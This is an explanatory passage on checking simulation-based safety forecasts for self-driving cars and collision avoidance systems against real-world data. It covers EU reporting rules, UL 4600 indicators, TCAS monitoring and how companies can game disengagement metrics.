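The EU regulation contains a promising check on forecasts from simulation. Every year, the manufacturer must report to the approval authority on how its vehicles performed and show that this is consistent with the safety assessment made before they went on sale. Most of the yearly figures are rates per hour or per kilometre. The manufacturer must also report serious collisions without delay.

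The regulation doesn't specify how large a difference counts as an inconsistency. Suppose a manufacturer forecast two collisions per million kilometres, and its vehicles have five in the first million. If the forecast were right, five or more would happen by chance about 5% of the time, so this is a warning but not proof that the forecast was wrong. Twenty collisions in 4 million kilometres, against a forecast of eight, would be much stronger evidence, because a count at least that high would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 times. A useful rule would state in advance how many collisions at each distance would trigger an investigation.

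Small fleets can't provide this kind of check for deaths. If 1,500 vehicles each drive 50,000 km in a year, they cover 75 million km. At the US fatality rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, the expected number of deaths over that distance is about 0.5. A fleet twice as dangerous would still have a 36% chance of a year without a death.

Larger fleets can provide more evidence. AFP cites an International Energy Agency estimate that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States reached 8,000 vehicles in 2025. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, together they would cover 400 million miles. Human drivers would cause about four deaths over that distance at the same American rate. But these vehicles belong to different companies and run different software, so the combined record could be good even if one fleet's record were bad.

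Operators usually compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, but the two groups record crashes differently. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark for human drivers is 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet logs three contacts per million miles, counting every scraped bumper. Its crash rate appears to be 58% higher than the human rate. But if only one of the three was serious enough for a human driver to have reported, the fleet's comparable rate is about 47% lower.

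Counting only crashes in which an airbag deploys avoids some of this, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone calls the police. But these crashes are rarer, so the comparison requires more miles of driving. A fleet that avoids snow and motorways should also be compared with people driving on the same streets in the same weather.

A favourable comparison with human drivers also wouldn't show that the simulator was right, because a fleet could crash half as often as people but three times as often as its developer forecast from simulation. Engineers should still want to know why the simulator was wrong, since they will probably use it to approve the next version of the software.

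Testing the simulator requires a forecast made before release, with separate rates for different kinds of crash, and a second run after release that replaces the assumed mix of roads and weather (the operational profile) with the actual one. If the second run removes the error, the assumed profile caused it; otherwise, the fault probably lies elsewhere in the simulation. The yearly reports that the EU requires manufacturers to send to authorities could provide the necessary data, but manufacturers don't have to publish them.

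### Checking the assumptions before a crash

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators to reveal bad assumptions sooner than crashes would. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim no longer has adequate support, even if nobody has been hurt.

In the earlier fog example, the taxiing aircraft's failure probability was about 2 in 10,000, half of it due to fog. Suppose its safety case relies on that figure, which assumes fog affects 1% of runs. After 1,000 real taxi operations, the operator finds 30 took place in fog. If 3% is the true share, the failure probability is about 4 in 10,000, twice the figure in the safety case. At that rate, 1,000 operations would produce about 0.4 violations on average, so detecting the error from violations alone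 would have taken far longer.

The operator should still check that the 30 foggy operations didn't all come from one unusual week.

Other indicators for the same aircraft could be the share of camera estimates that differ from satellite positioning by more than half a metre, or the number of emergency stops per 1,000 operations. Each needs a response agreed in advance, such as suspending operations in fog. Without one, staff may find reasons to raise the threshold when stopping would disrupt a busy schedule.

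Aviation already monitors TCAS in a similar way. Every time the system advises a pilot to climb or descend, it broadcasts the advisory. The FAA and others collect these broadcasts and combine them with tracks of nearby aircraft. Analysts can then check whether pilots respond as the simulations assume, and find where unnecessary alerts occur, without waiting for a collision. According to Katz and colleagues, such monitoring helped the developers of ACAS X greatly reduce unwanted alerts.

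These indicators can reveal only problems that someone has chosen to measure. EU rules partly address this by requiring manufacturers to report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios as well as known types of event.

### When the number becomes a target

A metric can become less informative once a company has a reason to improve it, an effect often called Goodhart's law. For example, California for years required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the cars disengaged, meaning that the software handed back control or the safety driver took over. People then ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

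A company can lower its disengagement rate without improving its software. Suppose its cars have two disengagements per 1,000 miles in a city centre and 0.1 per 1,000 miles on a motorway. If it drives 100,000 miles in the city, it reports 200 disengagements. If it moves 90% of those miles to the motorway, it reports 29, a fall of 85%.

The company could also reduce its disengagement count by telling its safety drivers to intervene later, which would make testing more dangerous. A cautious company that trains its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble would look worse. Disengagements are still useful to engineers, who can study why each one happened and simulate what the car would have done next. But the total is a poor basis for comparing companies, because it also depends on where they drive and what they tell their drivers.

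Minimising the risk ratio alone could have caused a similar problem. A collision avoidance system might issue advisories at the slightest sign of another aircraft, and pilots might then lose trust in it and ignore a necessary one. The designers of ACAS X included this trade-off in the optimisation, with a large penalty for a collision and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Evaluators also measure unnecessary alerts separately. Finding an acceptable balance took 15 months of testing and adjustment.

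A second metric helps only if it gets worse when someone manipulates the first. The number of unnecessary alerts does this for the risk ratio. For disengagements, one could count how often the car came dangerously close to something before the driver took over, separately for each type of road. Telling drivers to wait before taking over would then reduce disengagements but increase the number of close calls.

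Published test scenarios can have the same effect. The EU regulation includes a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, and a manufacturer could tune its software to these speeds. An authority can reduce the incentive to do this by varying the conditions without notice. The 2026 rules for valet parking partly allow this, since the authority can request additional scenarios from the system's operational design domain.
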